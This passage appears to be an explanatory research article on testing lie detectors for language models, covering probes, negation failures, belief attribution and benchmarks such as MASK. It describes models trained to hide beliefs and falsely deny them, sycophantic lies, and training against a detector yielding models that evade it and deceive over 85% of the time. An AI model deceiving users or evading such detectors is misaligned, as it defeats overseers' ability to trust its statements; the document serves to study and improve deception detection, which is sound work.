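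Further training can also make a detector worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before Llama-3.3-70B's developers trained it as an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A developer who continues training a model after testing a detector on it would need to test the detector again.

Some of these sycophantic answers may also not be lies. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics tells you that the answer is A, changing your mind may be sensible. The model may have done the same, in which case a probe that found no sign of lying would be right.

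### Disagreement without lying

A probe and a model's answer can also disagree because neither is fully reliable. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements they found in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, into three types. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's output is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. In "deception", the probe is right and the answer is wrong, both with high confidence. Liu and colleagues put this last term in quotation marks and make no claim about the model's intentions.

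Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers involved uncertainty in one or the other. "Deception" was common in only one of the three sets of questions, and the probe also made many errors there. GPT-J's answers on that set were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Since guessing would give 50%, the wrong answers look more like a failure to use information than like lies. On a set of science questions, the answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. This would be hard to explain if the probe read what the model knew and the model merely concealed it in its answers.

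A negation failure in the model's answer could also produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues call "deception". Suppose a model's middle layers correctly mark "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false, but later processing loses the effect of "not" and the model answers that the sentence is true. The model would then be confidently wrong even though the probe confidently classified the sentence correctly. Before calling this a lie, a researcher should ask the model whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. If it says yes, it isn't hiding the fact and has probably mishandled the negation.

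### Finding out what the model believed

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they must know what the model believed when it made them. A common method is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again in a situation that encourages lying, and count a changed answer as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the answer may have changed because the situation changed the model's belief. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself.

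In role-play, a model that says something false may not be lying, just as a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if writing a story. A false answer can also be a reflex, as it probably is in a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a stick insect, which fools predators without intending to.

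On Dennett's view, an inner representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary, which makes probes harder to justify. A chess program may regularly use a certain kind of attack even though no part of the program represents it. Similarly, a model could reliably behave like a liar even though no single direction in its activations marked its lies. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that anyone hoping to find deception inside a model must first explain how descriptions such as "it is deceiving us" relate to the model's mechanisms.

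In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. When one of these models translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it noted in its written reasoning that the user was female and used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it knew their gender, it reasoned that it did but should deny it, and then denied it. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, the models acted on the belief in 60% to 78% of cases on average, depending on which Qwen model they were trained from.

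The researchers compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements correctly labeled honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
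| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because they had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The problem is partly circular, since researchers can't prove that a model is lying unless they already have some way of detecting what it believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already detect.

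The statement probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy. The probe still ranked lies above honest statements fairly often, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. An earlier test of this kind of probe also had a misplaced cutoff. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed the method, reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies when set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the code had set the cutoff using readings from individual tokens instead of each response's average. With the cutoff corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios.

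Negation may explain part of the drop on trained lies. The researchers trained the statement probe on Azaria and Mitchell's facts, which contain hardly any negations, but a typical lie in the gender experiment was "I don't have any information about your gender". The control questions were about things the model didn't know, such as the user's age, so an honest reply would also be a denial. The probe therefore had to tell true denials from false ones. It was also near chance when a prompt, rather than training, made a model keep the same secret, so the model's training can't be the whole explanation. But these denials also differ from the probe's training facts because they are about the model's own knowledge. Measuring how much of the drop is due to negation would require a comparison with affirmative lies about the same subject.

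Other recent tests have found similar problems with new kinds of lie:

- Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to report their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. When a stronger model reviewed the examples, about a quarter of the labels changed.
- EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Each of them ranked lies and honest statements in reverse on at least one.
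- Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that probes trained on uninstructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed ones. In the other direction it was 0.89, which is a drawback because instructed lies are much easier to collect.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found the directions that best separate honest characters from deceptive ones, then trained probes using only those directions. This improved generalisation between most of their datasets, although they tested only models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

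### Studying honesty with fewer assumptions about belief

Some of these difficulties disappear if researchers set a more modest goal for lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will help auditors find bad behaviour. A detector can fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. It still has to work on denials, but researchers don't need to settle what the model believes.

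Another option is to keep belief and drop intention, so that a lie is any statement the speaker believes to be false. This makes lies easier to collect, but it also counts some statements that most people wouldn't call lies. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that writes that Ankara is in Turkey and that it will now give a deceptive answer, then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg, which would fool nobody.

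One can also define belief by what a model says when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put models in situations that rewarded a false answer about some fact. They then asked about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. Ten leading models from 2024 and early 2025 contradicted their unpressured answers in 27% to 63% of cases. Larger models gave more accurate unpressured answers but weren't more honest.

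This method assumes that a belief is a stable pattern of answers, as an interpretationist might, and that the belief persists when the model is put under pressure. It doesn't require an inner representation. Consistency is also a condition for belief. If a model's unpressured answers on a matter conflict, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief about it, so nothing the model says about it under pressure counts as a lie.

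As a result, a model could seem more honest because it mishandles "not". Suppose a model lies about 40 facts out of 100, for an honesty score of 60%. If the unpressured questions included negated versions, and the model got these wrong for 20 of the 40 facts, the method would reclassify those 20 lies as cases of no belief. The score would rise to 80%, although the model's behaviour under pressure hadn't changed. When measuring honesty, it would be better to report inconsistent cases separately than to count them towards the score.

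Lie detectors can use follow-up questions instead of evaluating the original statement. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after each suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on the answers. Many of the questions had nothing to do with the lie, and some were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's lies also worked on other models and on sycophantic lies. Because the classifier uses only the answers, a lie containing "not" should be no harder to detect than any other.

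The method still requires attributing beliefs to the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gives the right one under ordinary prompts, which assumes that the model keeps its knowledge when the prompt changes. The classifier also depends on lies about different topics having similar effects on later answers. Cooney and colleagues found that this was true of many prompted lies but not of the lies they trained models to tell, where the method did no better than guessing.

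A judge that reads only the conversation may need even less. EleutherAI's contest entry had a small model answer the question itself and check the suspect's claims against its own knowledge. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect raised this only to 0.945. Such a judge mostly detects falsehoods, and calling them lies requires assuming that the suspect knows what the judge knows.

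EleutherAI showed that a judge can detect some lies by relying on this assumption. The researchers selected 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then scripted the same reply to all of them, that the model was sorry but didn't know. The wording therefore couldn't reveal whether the reply was true. Three judges still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because models tend to know the same things. Such a judge would be of little help when a model lies about something only it knows, such as its own plans.

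Trainers can teach a model to make true statements without assuming it has beliefs, because they can compare its output with the facts. But this works only where they can check the facts, and it rewards accuracy rather than honesty, so a model that sincerely repeats a common misconception gets the same penalty as one that lies. Trainers can reward honesty more directly with a lie detector, but then they rely on all the assumptions behind it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that the result depends partly on how many lies the detector catches. Training against a detector could produce models that evaded it and deceived more than 85% of the time, but training against one that caught enough lies could produce honest models.

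A detector with a negation failure would be especially harmful here. Training with the detector from the table would penalise 95% of honest denials and let 95% of false ones pass, so it would consistently favour false denials over honest ones.

### Negation as a test of the detector

Checking how a detector handles negation takes little work. A researcher can negate a list of plain facts in an afternoon, whereas Cooney and colleagues had to train 13 models to obtain statements they could be confident were lies. About a hundred negated sentences are enough to expose a serious fault. A detector that is right 95% of the time would usually score between 91% and 99% on them, so a score of 80% would be a clear warning.

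Researchers should report lie-detection results separately for affirmative and negated statements, and count missed lies separately from false alarms. A detector with an overall accuracy of 77% could be moderately reliable on all statements or nearly always wrong about negated ones. They should also report AUROC for each type of statement, because it shows whether the detector's scores no longer distinguish lies from true statements, rank them in reverse, or only need a different cutoff.

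A probe whose readings for a statement and its negation sum to one still needs to be tested on known facts. Contrast-consistent search met the sum-to-one requirement almost perfectly but got nearly half of its answers wrong.

A lie detector that fails on negated statements should not be used to assess denials until it is repaired. Passing a negation test shows that a detector avoids one known error, but Bürger and colleagues designed their method to handle negation and it still did poorly on longer conversations.

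Detectors that use the question "Did you lie?" need a slightly different check, which is whether asking "Was your answer truthful?" produces the opposite reply. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for the two questions and got similar median accuracies on prompted lies, 0.82 and 0.79. A stricter test would be to ask both questions about the same statement and see whether the verdicts agree.

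Short sentences about cities are a good start, but a dishonest model is unlikely to say them. A harder test would use pairs of nearly identical denials, one true and one false, such as "I don't know your age" and "I don't know your gender" from a model that has secretly assumed the user's gender.
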